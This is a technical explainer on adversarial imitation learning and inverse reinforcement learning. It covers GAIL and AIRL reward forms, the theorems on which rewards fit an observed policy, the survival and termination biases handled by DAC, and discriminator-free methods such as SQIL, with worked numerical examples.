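| D/(1−D) | 3.00 | 0.33 | 1 | Forward KL |

The divergences add up as the rewards do, so reverse KL equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence plus twice KL(m‖ρ_E). All four rewards are higher where the learner goes too rarely and lower where it goes too often. The reward log D is never positive and has no lower bound, so it mainly punishes behaviour that the expert avoids, whereas −log(1−D) is never negative and has no upper bound, so it mainly encourages behaviour that the learner has neglected.

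Ghasemipour and colleagues list log D as GAIL's reward and say that GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If D is the probability that a sample came from the expert, the derivative gives −log(1−D) instead. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) also lists log D for GAIL, but its experiments use the log-ratio reward, because a reward that is always positive favours long episodes and one that is always negative favours short ones.

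The forward KL reward D/(1−D) equals ρ_E/ρ_π, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists it in that form. It closely resembles the reward π_E/π that turned behavioural cloning into a policy gradient, but uses occupancy measures in place of action probabilities. Ghasemipour and colleagues use a different reward for forward KL, −h·exp(h), where h is the log-ratio. Its average over the learner's behaviour is minus the forward KL, but the reward changes with the learner, so an update that treats it as fixed may not reduce that divergence. For a state-action pair that the expert visits three times as often as the learner, this reward is −3.30, which discourages visits that the learner should make more often. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed this and interpreted it as the learner covering the expert's behaviour "from outwards to inwards". In their tests, this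 reward did about as well as the log-ratio reward, which the derivation alone doesn't explain.

### A reward for being where the expert goes

Because ρ(s,a) = ρ(s)π(a|s), where ρ(s) is the share of time spent in a state, the log-ratio reward splits into two parts:

log(ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a)) = [log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s)] + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)).

The part in brackets is the log-probability reward plus the entropy term from the previous derivation. The last term, which is new, rewards the learner for being in states the expert visits more often than the learner does.

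When the racing car leaves the track and then drives on the grass exactly as the expert would, the log-probability reward penalizes it once, for the wrong turn. If the expert spends 0.1% of its time on the grass and the learner spends half, the new term adds log(0.001/0.5) = −6.2 to the learner's reward at every step on the grass, even though each action there is right.

### The reward disappears when imitation succeeds

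The log-probability reward is fixed before training starts. A discriminator's reward depends on the current learner, so it is valid only near the policy that produced it. In the courier's choice at the junction alone, the expert takes the river path, the bridge and the hill with probabilities 0.61, 0.37 and 0.02. The learner's probabilities are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the log-ratio rewards are −0.45, 2.92 and −0.08. A learner that fully maximised this reward would take the bridge every time, and its reverse KL from the expert would rise from 0.38 to 0.99. The next discriminator would then push it strongly back towards the river path. GAIL avoids these swings by updating the policy in small steps and recalculating the reward after each one.

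When the learner matches the expert, no classifier can do better than chance, and D is 0.5 for every pair that either of them visits. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives this as the reason GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward function. A new learner trained on the final log-ratio reward would get zero whatever it did, so the final discriminator contains no information about what the expert wants or even does.

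Real discriminators never reach this ideal exactly. A trained one will still score some pairs higher than others because its training is incomplete. For pairs that neither policy visits, the formula for the best D gives zero divided by zero, so the output depends on how the network generalises.

### Building the learner's probability into the discriminator

Finn and colleagues proposed a way to keep something useful. The learner's own probabilities are known, so the discriminator doesn't have to learn them. For whole trajectories, they write

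D(τ) = p̂(τ)/(p̂(τ) + p_π(τ)),

where p_π(τ) is the learner's probability of the trajectory, which the program fills in, and p̂(τ) is the learned part. If the expert takes a path 30% of the time and the learner 10%, the best D is 0.75. Once the learner also reaches 30%, the best D is 0.5. An ordinary discriminator has to learn first one number and then the other. In the new form, the learned part should be 0.3 both times.

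Finn and colleagues then model p̂ as an exponentiated total reward divided by a constant Z, as maximum entropy IRL does. They prove that this version of adversarial training is equivalent to guided cost learning, an existing IRL algorithm. Training the discriminator gives the same gradient for the reward as IRL does, and the optimal Z estimates the constant that makes the path probabilities sum to 1. The learner maximizes the learned reward plus entropy. GAIL's discriminator has no separate reward term, so they conclude that the reward cannot be recovered from it.

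Whole trajectories give noisy estimates, and in Fu and colleagues' experiments a discriminator trained on them overfitted easily. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses single state-action pairs:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a))/(exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

The log-ratio reward is then f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Averaged over the learner's behaviour, this is reinforcement learning with reward f and an entropy weight of 1, the same problem as before with f in the place of log π_E. At success D is 0.5, so exp(f) must equal π, which by then equals π_E. The learned part has converged to log π_E. (If the training data contain unequal numbers of expert and learner examples, f also includes a constant.)

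Until the learner matches the expert, f depends on the learner. AIRL's discriminator formula includes π(a|s) but not how often the learner visits the state, so the best f is log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)), as Arenz and Neumann show. The second term goes to zero as the learner's state visits come to match the expert's.

A new learner trained on the final f would reproduce the expert, unlike one trained on GAIL's final discriminator. But f is the same log-probability reward as before, so it still rewards the old behaviour after the environment changes. It also gives no information beyond the trained policy, because anyone with a learner that matches the expert can compute log π directly.

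### Separating the reward from the shaping

To get closer to the expert's own reward, Fu and colleagues use the fact that many rewards lead to the same policy. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. When these additions are discounted and summed along a path, they cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. No action can change that term, so the optimal policy stays the same.

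For a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 and deterministic transitions, log π_E is the true reward with shaping added:

log π_E(a|s) = r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s).

For the courier's river path, this is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 4.99 = −0.49, the log of 61%. Fu and colleagues therefore give the learned part the same structure,

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

and restrict g to depend on the state alone. The hope is that h will absorb the shaping and leave the expert's reward in g. They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals V plus a constant, under these conditions:

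- The expert is soft-optimal with a known entropy weight and discount factor.
- The expert's true reward depends only on the current state.
- Transitions are deterministic. When outcomes are uncertain, f is only an estimate of log π_E from a single sample.
- All states are linked. Two states count as linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.
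- The discriminator is optimal and the learner has matched the expert.

The courier's problem does not meet the second condition. The bridge and the hill both lead from the junction to the door, so this formula gives them the same f. To fit the expert, f would have to be −0.99 for the bridge and −3.99 for the hill. A modeller could fix this by making "on the bridge" and "on the hill" separate states with their own rewards, but would first have to know that the courier's penalties come from being in those places.

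Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on randomly generated problems where the second condition held. Each had 16 states and four actions, with a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. When g could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward instead. The improvement therefore depends on restricting g to the state, which is an assumption the modeller makes about the expert.

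Albaba and colleagues raise a different objection, that AIRL's reward remains tied to the discriminator and guides the learner in too little detail on complex tasks. They train a second agent to choose the learner's rewards, and they use the discriminator's output to reward that agent. The second agent can reward the learner for different things early and late in training. A reward chosen this way may train the learner well, but it is even less likely to describe what the expert wants.

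### Imitation without an adversary

Fu and colleagues justified AIRL by arguing that its discriminator follows the gradient of maximum causal entropy IRL. Arenz and Neumann show that the two gradients are only guaranteed to agree once the learner matches the expert, so the argument does not explain why training gets there. They offer another derivation, which they call non-adversarial imitation learning. Let π_old be the policy that the discriminator was trained on, with occupancy measure ρ_old. The new reward is

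log(ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_old(s,a)) + log π_old(a|s),

and the learner maximises it together with entropy at weight 1. Compared with the adversarial version, this adds a penalty for moving away from π_old. AIRL has the same objective, since the best f is equal to this reward.

At the junction, the extra term changes the three rewards from −0.45, 2.92 and −0.08 to −0.49, −0.99 and −3.99. These are the expert's log-probabilities, so the soft-optimal response is the expert's policy, and the learner reaches it in a single update.

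Arenz and Neumann's claim that any improvement on this objective, however large, brings the learner closer to the expert in reverse KL, provided the discriminator is optimal, holds for one-step problems, but longer episodes need a stronger penalty than the one they use. Suppose the expert chooses between two branches 60% and 40% of the time, then stays in the chosen branch for the rest of an episode averaging 100 steps (γ = 0.99). The old learner chooses them 80% and 20% of the time. Each step in the first branch earns a reward of log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29, and each step in the second earns log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. Over an episode, these rewards far outweigh the penalty on a single choice, so the soft-optimal learner takes the second branch almost every time and ends up further from the expert than before. Multiplying the penalty by the average episode length, 1/(1−γ), gives exactly 60% and 40%. With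 a penalty weight of 1, AIRL still needs small updates.

Large updates can still work in practice. In a simulated running task, Arenz and Neumann's algorithm made 10,000 policy updates per round, while a related adversarial method worked best with one. They present this as a sign that the two kinds of training behave differently, not as proof that theirs is better.

Barde, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, remove the reinforcement learning step. Their discriminator compares a trajectory's probability under the learner with its probability under a second, trainable policy. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both and cancel. The discriminator is optimal when the trainable policy gives trajectories the same probabilities as the expert does, so this policy becomes the next learner. The discriminator has the same form as the one in Finn and colleagues'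 IRL method, but the procedure never calculates or maximises a reward.

Paul Christiano, one of Finn's co-authors, made a related remark in a comment on *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019), a post about a proposal to train a model to imitate many copies of itself working together. Christiano wrote that by "imitation learning" he usually meant an adversarial objective, an energy-based model (one that gives each output a probability proportional to an exponentiated score), or IRL followed by reinforcement learning, "all of which seem roughly equivalent". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that IRL followed by reinforcement learning is one way to imitate, as is behavioural cloning. He thought the IRL approach might generalise better from fewer demonstrations.

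The equivalence is weaker for a learner that can't match the expert, since the methods minimise different divergences.

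## Theorems: which rewards are compatible with an observed policy

A reward is compatible with a policy if the policy is soft-optimal for it in the given environment. The log-probability reward is compatible with the expert's policy, but so are infinitely many others. Cao and colleagues give one formula for every compatible reward, and it also shows what observed behaviour can't determine about the reward.

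### The theorem and its proof

Let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes π_E soft-optimal, with v as the expert's value function, and that no other rewards make π_E soft-optimal. The expectation is over the next state s′ after action a. The expert must give every action some probability, as every soft-optimal policy does.

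Such a reward is compatible with π_E because v solves the equation for the soft-optimal value, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). If V = v, then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] = λ log π_E(a|s) + v(s). The right-hand side of the value equation is then v(s) + λ log Σ π_E(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one.

It is also the only solution. Suppose V is another, and let g = (V − v)/λ. Substituting gives

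exp(g(s)) = Σ π_E(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)]), summed over the actions a.

The right-hand side is an average of terms that are each at least exp(γ min g). In the state where g is smallest, this gives min g ≥ γ min g, and since γ < 1, min g cannot be negative. The same argument in the state where g is largest shows that max g cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the soft-optimal policy exp((Q − v)/λ) is π_E.

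Conversely, if π_E is soft-optimal for a reward r with value function V, then λ log π_E(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), and rearranging gives the formula with v = V.

Counting parameters gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because its probabilities sum to one in each state. That leaves n free parameters, one value of v for each state. One of them is harmless, because raising v by the same amount in every state adds a constant to every reward, which changes no choice in any environment.

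Setting v = 0 gives the log-probability reward. An expert with this reward has the same value in every state, so it can choose actions by immediate reward alone. Cao and colleagues argue that maximum entropy IRL tacitly assumes such a short-sighted expert, because the method makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Their claim is too strong for deterministic tasks without discounting, where a far-sighted soft-optimal expert produces the same path probabilities.

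### Two rewards that fit the same behaviour

Consider two states, X and Y, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In each state the expert can stay or go to the other one. It goes from X to Y with probability 0.8, and stays in Y with probability 0.8. Here are two compatible rewards:

| Choice | Expert's probability | Reward if v = 0 | Reward if v(X) = 0 and v(Y) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from X to Y | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 |
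| Stay in X | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Stay in Y | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Go from Y to X | 0.2 | −1.61 | 8.39 |

An expert with the second reward gets 8.39 for leaving Y but −9.22 for returning. Leaving and coming straight back earns 0.09 after discounting, while staying for two steps earns 1.48, so the expert usually stays.

Now suppose someone blocks the exit, so that both actions in Y lead back to Y. The two actions then have the same future, so only their immediate rewards matter. With the first reward, the expert still chooses "stay" 80% of the time. With the second, "go" earns 8.39 at every step, and the expert chooses it more than 99.9% of the time. Both rewards fit the original behaviour exactly, so no amount of data from the original environment could show which prediction is right.

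The two couriers who divided their trips identically until the city abolished the toll are another example. Raising v by 1 at the junction changes the first courier's rewards into the second's.

### Potential shaping when the environment changes

With Φ = −v, the extra terms in the theorem are the potential shaping used in AIRL, averaged over the next state, so compatible rewards differ only by shaping. Cao and colleagues recount that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. This seems to contradict the example, where two such rewards had different optimal policies once the exit was blocked.

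True shaping depends on where the agent actually arrives, whereas a reward written as r(s,a) assumes the old destination. Because "go" used to lead to X, the 8.39 for leaving Y includes the term −0.9 × v(X), which is zero. If the reward were recalculated for arrival in Y, it would be −1.61 + 10 − 9 = −0.61, and the expert would again stay 80% of the time. We cannot tell from the old data whether the expert likes leaving itself or what leaving used to lead to.

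The observed policy constrains the reward even less if the reward can also depend on the next state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider all the state-action pairs whose outcomes change between two environments. For any average rewards one picks for those pairs in the new environment, some reward function has those averages and also fits the old data. In the example, "go" never led from Y to Y before the change, so the reward for that transition could be anything. Knowing all of the expert's action values would not help. The results below avoid this problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action.

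An expert who maximises return with no entropy bonus reveals even less about the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that each action the expert avoids can then carry its own penalty of any size above zero, in addition to the free value for each state. If the expert always went to Y and stayed there, the penalty for leaving could be 0.01 or 1,000. With a soft-optimal expert, such as the courier, an observer can infer the size of the gap from the expert's choices, provided the observer knows the entropy weight, which depends on how rational the expert is.

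### Observing the expert in a second environment

Blocking the exit creates the ambiguity in the prediction, but watching the expert after the change also removes it. In the blocked state Y, the odds of "go" over "stay" are

0.25 × exp(0.9 × (v(Y) − v(X))).

If the expert stays 80% of the time, the difference in value is 0. If it chooses each action half the time, the difference is 1.54. Either way, the reward is now determined up to a constant.

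Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two soft-optimal experts who share a reward but face different transitions or have different discount factors. Writing the reward once for each expert and subtracting gives one equation for each state-action pair:

(v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)]) − (v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]) = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s).

There are nk equations and 2n unknown values. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a computable test for whether the equations determine everything except the harmless constant. They do if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1. The test extends to more than two experts. The two-state example passes, with a rank of 3. Rolland and colleagues also found the required rank of 35 in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18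 states and five actions.

The second expert can also act in the same environment with a different discount factor, such as γ = 0.5. With the log-probability reward, it would behave exactly as the first expert does, because future value is zero for both. With the second reward from the example, it would leave Y 93% of the time, because the loss from returning now counts for less. This method works if actions differ enough in where they lead. More precisely, subtracting each action's transition matrix from that of a reference action and stacking the results must give a matrix of rank n − 1.

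A single expert facing a deadline can supply similar evidence if its reward does not change over time. From its last choice, an observer can infer the differences between the rewards for actions in each state, because only a final reward follows, which the observer is assumed to know. The observer can then infer from earlier choices how much the expert values reaching one state over another. In the two-state example, episodes of two steps are enough. In general, Cao and colleagues require that the expert can reach every state at the end of the episode and that different action sequences produce sufficiently varied patterns of state visits.

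Some features of a reward cannot be inferred, however many experts one observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments containing a variable that evolves independently of the expert's actions, such as the weather. A courier who enjoys sunny days cannot act on that preference, so observing the courier does not reveal it. This omission is harmless as long as no one can control the weather, but a planner that could change the weather would make mistakes if it used the inferred reward.

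Predicting an expert's behaviour in a new environment does not require identifying the whole reward. The existing observations are enough if observing another expert in the new environment would not narrow the set of compatible rewards further. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid world with 400 states and random wind. Observing four experts, each facing a different distribution of wind directions, was not enough to identify the reward, but any reward compatible with all four produced the right policy for other wind distributions.

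### Environments that differ too little

The rank condition assumes perfect knowledge of each policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which two environments satisfy the condition, but the reward still cannot be recovered from them in practice. The reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

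An IRL algorithm that returned the exact negative of the true reward would fit the first expert perfectly, because that expert's actions have no consequences and it chooses evenly between them. The negated reward would nearly fit the second expert too, even though the rank condition holds for every β above zero. With β = 0.1, the second expert takes the special action 48% of the time, while the negated reward implies 52%. Telling the two rewards apart reliably takes over a thousand observations of that choice, and with β = 0.01 it takes over a hundred thousand.

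The mistake becomes serious in an environment where the agent has more control. Suppose the agent can stay in state 1 or leave, and always returns after one step away. The expert would stay 66% of the time, but an agent with the negated reward would stay only 36%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of distance. In each environment, the reward changes that leave the policy unaffected form a linear subspace. Two environments identify the reward if these subspaces share only the constants, and they do so reliably if the angles between the remaining directions are large. If the angles are large enough, a reward that nearly fits both experts also performs well under any other transitions. A reward learned from a single expert is guaranteed to perform well only under small changes to that expert's environment. Cao and colleagues had already warned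 that their equations must be well conditioned, or small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

### Choosing where to watch

A researcher who can alter the environment can also choose the most informative version. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations in each available environment. Once they have a rough estimate of the reward, they request the next demonstration in the environment where the expert's policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that remain uncertain.

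They bound the loss from using the inferred reward in a new environment by a sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the available ones, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it. If only the original two-state environment were available, the difference v(Y) − v(X) would be such a part. The proof assumes that the expert is soft-optimal with a known entropy weight and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features. An extension allows for an imperfect expert but introduces an additional error.

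Their experiments used randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, they tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss in entropy-regularised return, multiplied by 100. Every pair of environments in the first set differed by a similar amount, while the differences in the second set varied.

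| Method | Similar differences | Varied differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial cycle phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

A reward inferred from one environment transferred worse than a copied policy. The usual argument for IRL is that rewards transfer to new situations better than policies do, but here they did so only when the demonstrations came from several environments. GAIL's result is consistent with the derivation in which its discriminator's reward becomes uninformative once imitation succeeds.

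The best method skipped the initial phase that the guarantee depends on, so the theory does not yet explain why it worked so well. In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to match cycling's result with 100. It often chose mazes with no reachable goal. In such a maze, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random if the layout is open, which shows that all reachable squares have the same reward.

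### Narrowing the set by assumption

When a second environment is unavailable, a researcher can instead rule out some rewards in advance, for example by assuming, as AIRL does, that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example, both actions in X then have the same reward, so the expert's 4-to-1 preference for going must come entirely from the difference in value between the next states. This gives 0.9 × (v(Y) − v(X)) = log 4, so v(Y) − v(X) = 1.54. The choice in Y gives the same equation, and the reward is −1.61 in X and −0.07 in Y, up to a constant.

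A state-only reward does not always exist. If the expert stayed in Y only 70% of the time, the two states would give contradictory equations, so no state-only reward would fit. Cao and colleagues show that when one exists and transitions are deterministic, it is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked in the sense described for AIRL. The result extends to random transitions if the actions are varied enough. They also found the original AIRL condition imprecise about the role of actions, and insufficient on some readings. Finding a state-only reward that fits does not confirm that the expert's reward depends only on the state, because the log-probability reward fits equally well and depends on the action.

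Known features can similarly narrow the set of compatible rewards. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm choosing how much to invest while its productivity varied independently of its decisions. Two experts' policies were not enough to identify the reward when its form was unrestricted. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, which was the form they had built into the simulation, they recovered the weights exactly.

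Another approach is to prefer simple rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that can change over time, which adds a free value for every state at every step. They look for the compatible reward with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the end of the episode and extends one constant reward backwards for as long as it is compatible with the policy, then starts a new one. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes. For rewards built from unknown features, they look for the smallest number of features, a harder problem that they solve approximately. Neither criterion uses evidence that the expert's reward is simple, and several rewards may tie for simplest.

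Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it in the long run. Exactly one reward meets this criterion. For the two-state expert, which spends 80% of its time in Y, this reward is −0.40 for moving from X to Y, −1.16 for staying in X, 0.29 for staying in Y and −0.47 for moving from Y to X.

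Belomestny and colleagues write in the abstract that this method "resolves this ambiguity", but in the introduction they describe it more modestly, as selecting a representative of the compatible rewards without removing the ambiguity. They show that an error in the estimated policy causes only a comparable error in the reward, and that the estimate converges to the least-squares representative as demonstrations accumulate. This representative may be far from the expert's actual reward. Because the weights depend on the expert's visits, the method would generally select a different representative in each environment, even if the expert's reward stayed the same.

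The criterion matters as soon as the environment changes. All four rewards below fit the original two-state behaviour perfectly:

| Reward | v(Y) − v(X) | Chance of choosing "stay" after the exit from Y is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0 | 80% |
| Least squares | 0.69 | 68% |
| State-only | 1.54 | 50% |
| Second reward in the example | 10 | 0.05% |

### What comparisons add to demonstrations

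People's stated preferences between pieces of behaviour are another source of data about rewards. Skalse and colleagues compare data sources by which rewards each would leave possible with unlimited data. One source is less ambiguous than another if it rules out every reward the other does and at least one more.

In the two-state example, comparing complete trajectories from a single starting state does not resolve the ambiguity, because shaping changes all their returns by the same amount. Comparing trajectories that start in different states does reveal how the values of those states differ.

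Comparisons of short fragments are more informative. With the log-probability reward, staying in Y for one step (−0.22) is better than leaving it (−1.61). With the second reward, leaving (8.39) is better than staying (0.78). Skalse and colleagues prove that enough such comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. They assume that people sometimes choose the worse fragment, and do so more often when the two are close in value. We can then infer the size of the gap from how often people make this mistake. If they never made it, we could infer only which fragment is better.

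The order alone is not always enough to compute an optimal policy, even in an unchanged environment. If we know only that someone prefers A to B and B to C, we can't tell whether they would take B over an even gamble between A and C. With the other sources that Skalse and colleagues compare, any reward that fits the data yields an optimal policy in the same environment.

The result for fragments also assumes that people judge each fragment only by the rewards within it. Someone watching a clip of an agent leaving Y may instead judge it by where the agent is heading, and their answers would then reflect action values, as demonstrations do. Combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues found that most sources leave similar ambiguity within one environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

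## Simulated control tasks, where the true reward is known

Researchers usually test imitation methods on simulated robot tasks, where they know the true reward and can hide it from the learner. They train an expert on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, record some of its episodes, and give the imitation algorithm only the recordings. Afterwards they can score the learner by the true reward, compare any reward it inferred with the true one, and train a new learner on the inferred reward to see how well it does. This design favours the algorithms, because the expert learned by maximising a reward, which may not be true of a person.

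Many of these tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its robots include the one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Humanoid, and they earn reward mainly for moving forward. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls over.

### Rewards for surviving and for stopping

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found that some of GAIL's success on these tasks had little to do with the demonstrations. The paper replaced the trained discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so the reward −log(1−D) was 0.69 at every step. Because the robot received this reward for every step it stayed up, it learned not to fall without using the demonstrations. On Hopper, it scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning.

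The problem comes from how implementations handle the end of an episode. Most stop adding rewards there, which is equivalent to giving zero reward from then on. Rewards that are positive at every step therefore encourage the learner to prolong the episode, while rewards that are always negative, such as log D, encourage it to end the episode early. The log-ratio reward can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily detects the learner, so most rewards are negative and the learner may end the episode early.

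Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which a wandering policy beats the expert under GAIL's own reward. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. The learner moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. With natural logarithms, the best discriminator gives these rewards:

| Move | Share of expert's steps | Share of learner's steps | D | Reward −log(1−D) |
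|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. A learner that went back and forth forever would earn 34.8. The detour earns more than the expert's route for any γ above 0.73.

This seems to contradict the derivation of GAIL, in which the divergence is lowest when the learner matches the expert. The derivation assumes that every policy makes the same total number of discounted visits, so adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change which policy is best. When episodes vary in length, a policy collects the constant more times in longer episodes.

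Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, DAC, restores the assumption by adding an absorbing state, which follows the end of an episode and leads only to itself. An extra input to the discriminator indicates when the learner is in this state, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other. In the example, the expert reaches the absorbing state sooner and spends more time there. When the best discriminator is recalculated with that state included, the expert's route has a higher return than the detour, 70.0 compared with 69.0.

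The absorbing state helped most in tasks where speed matters. People wearing virtual-reality headsets steered a simulated robot arm to touch a block or push one block against another. With 600 of these demonstrations and the reward −log(1−D), the learner failed completely without the absorbing state, while DAC quickly learned to imitate. DAC also reuses experience from earlier policies, so it needed about a tenth as many simulated steps on average. GAIL had needed up to 25 million steps on some MuJoCo tasks.

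Variable episode lengths also make results hard to interpret, because the point at which an episode ends reveals information about the true reward. For this reason, the imitation software library blocks training GAIL or AIRL on such tasks by default. According to its documentation, most of these tasks are easy to convert to a fixed length.

### Neutral rewards and constant rewards

A simpler remedy is to keep the zero reward at the end and use a reward that can be positive or negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls such rewards neutral and recommends the log-ratio reward. Its argument assumes an idealised discriminator that gives +R for each expert action and −R for any other. A learner that loops must take a non-expert action on each pass, and the penalty cancels what it gained. If non-expert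 actions earn 0 instead of −R, there is no penalty, and looping beats finishing the task whenever γ is above 0.618.

The tests used five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it first has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Episodes in these two worlds end only when the agent succeeds or time runs out. Episodes in the other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and in DistShift it must avoid lava. The table shows how often each learner succeeded in 60 test episodes.

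| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant, log 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Log-ratio | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The constant reward of −0.69 per step contains no information about the expert, yet learners trained on it solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal is the only way to stop the negative rewards. They also did better than learners trained with a GAIL discriminator and the reward −log(1−D) in four of the five tasks. In GoToDoor, a learner with the constant reward heads for the nearest door, which has a one-in-four chance of being red.

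Jena and colleagues attribute DAC's weaker results to its absorbing state, which is the same after success and failure. The discriminator can still penalise opening the wrong door, but only for one step, while the absorbing state's reward applies for all the time that follows. They tested their own version of DAC, which did not reuse old experience, so the comparison is not quite with the original algorithm.

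They call neutral rewards unbiased, but all five tasks reward finishing quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues' objection to the log-ratio reward was about robots that need to stay upright, and a result from Arulkumaran and Lillrank fits it. They gave seven imitation methods the same tuning budget on four simulated robots, used the log-ratio reward for GAIL and left out absorbing states. On Hopper, GAIL scored 13, AIRL 445 and behavioural cloning 1,006. GAIL's score suggests that the robot fell almost at once, although they did not test that explanation. Their main recommendation was to try methods without a discriminator first.

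### A reward of 1 for doing what the expert did

Random expert distillation, which Ruohan Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, is one way to avoid a discriminator. In problems with finitely many states, it gives a reward of 1 for any state-action pair in the demonstrations and 0 for every other pair. With continuous states, exact matches almost never happen, so the method trains a network to predict the outputs of a fixed random network on the expert's data. The trained network predicts poorly on unfamiliar inputs, and the reward falls as its error grows.

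SQIL (Reddy et al., 2020) trains on equal amounts of expert and learner data, with a reward of 1 for every expert step and 0 for every learner step. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) points out that a state-action pair that appears in both halves has an average reward of ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E and ρ_π are how often the expert and the learner visit that pair. The best discriminator would output the same value, so SQIL gets a discriminator's reward without training a discriminator, and this reward changes as the learner does.

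Ciosek proves that a truly fixed reward of 1 and 0 is enough to copy a deterministic expert, in three steps:

1. With enough data, the expert rarely does anything that is missing from the recordings, so it would earn almost 1 per step. A learner that maximises this reward earns at least as much.
2. A deterministic expert takes only one action in each state, so whenever the learner earns 1 it is doing exactly what the expert would do there.
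3. A long run of agreement brings the learner into each state about as often as the expert, wherever the run began.

The learner then does nearly as well as the expert on any reward between 0 and 1, including the hidden one. To keep the loss below η per step, this guarantee requires at least 800nτ³/η² recorded steps, where n is the number of states and τ is roughly the number of steps before the expert's starting point stops mattering. For 20 states, τ = 5 and η = 0.1, that is 200 million steps.

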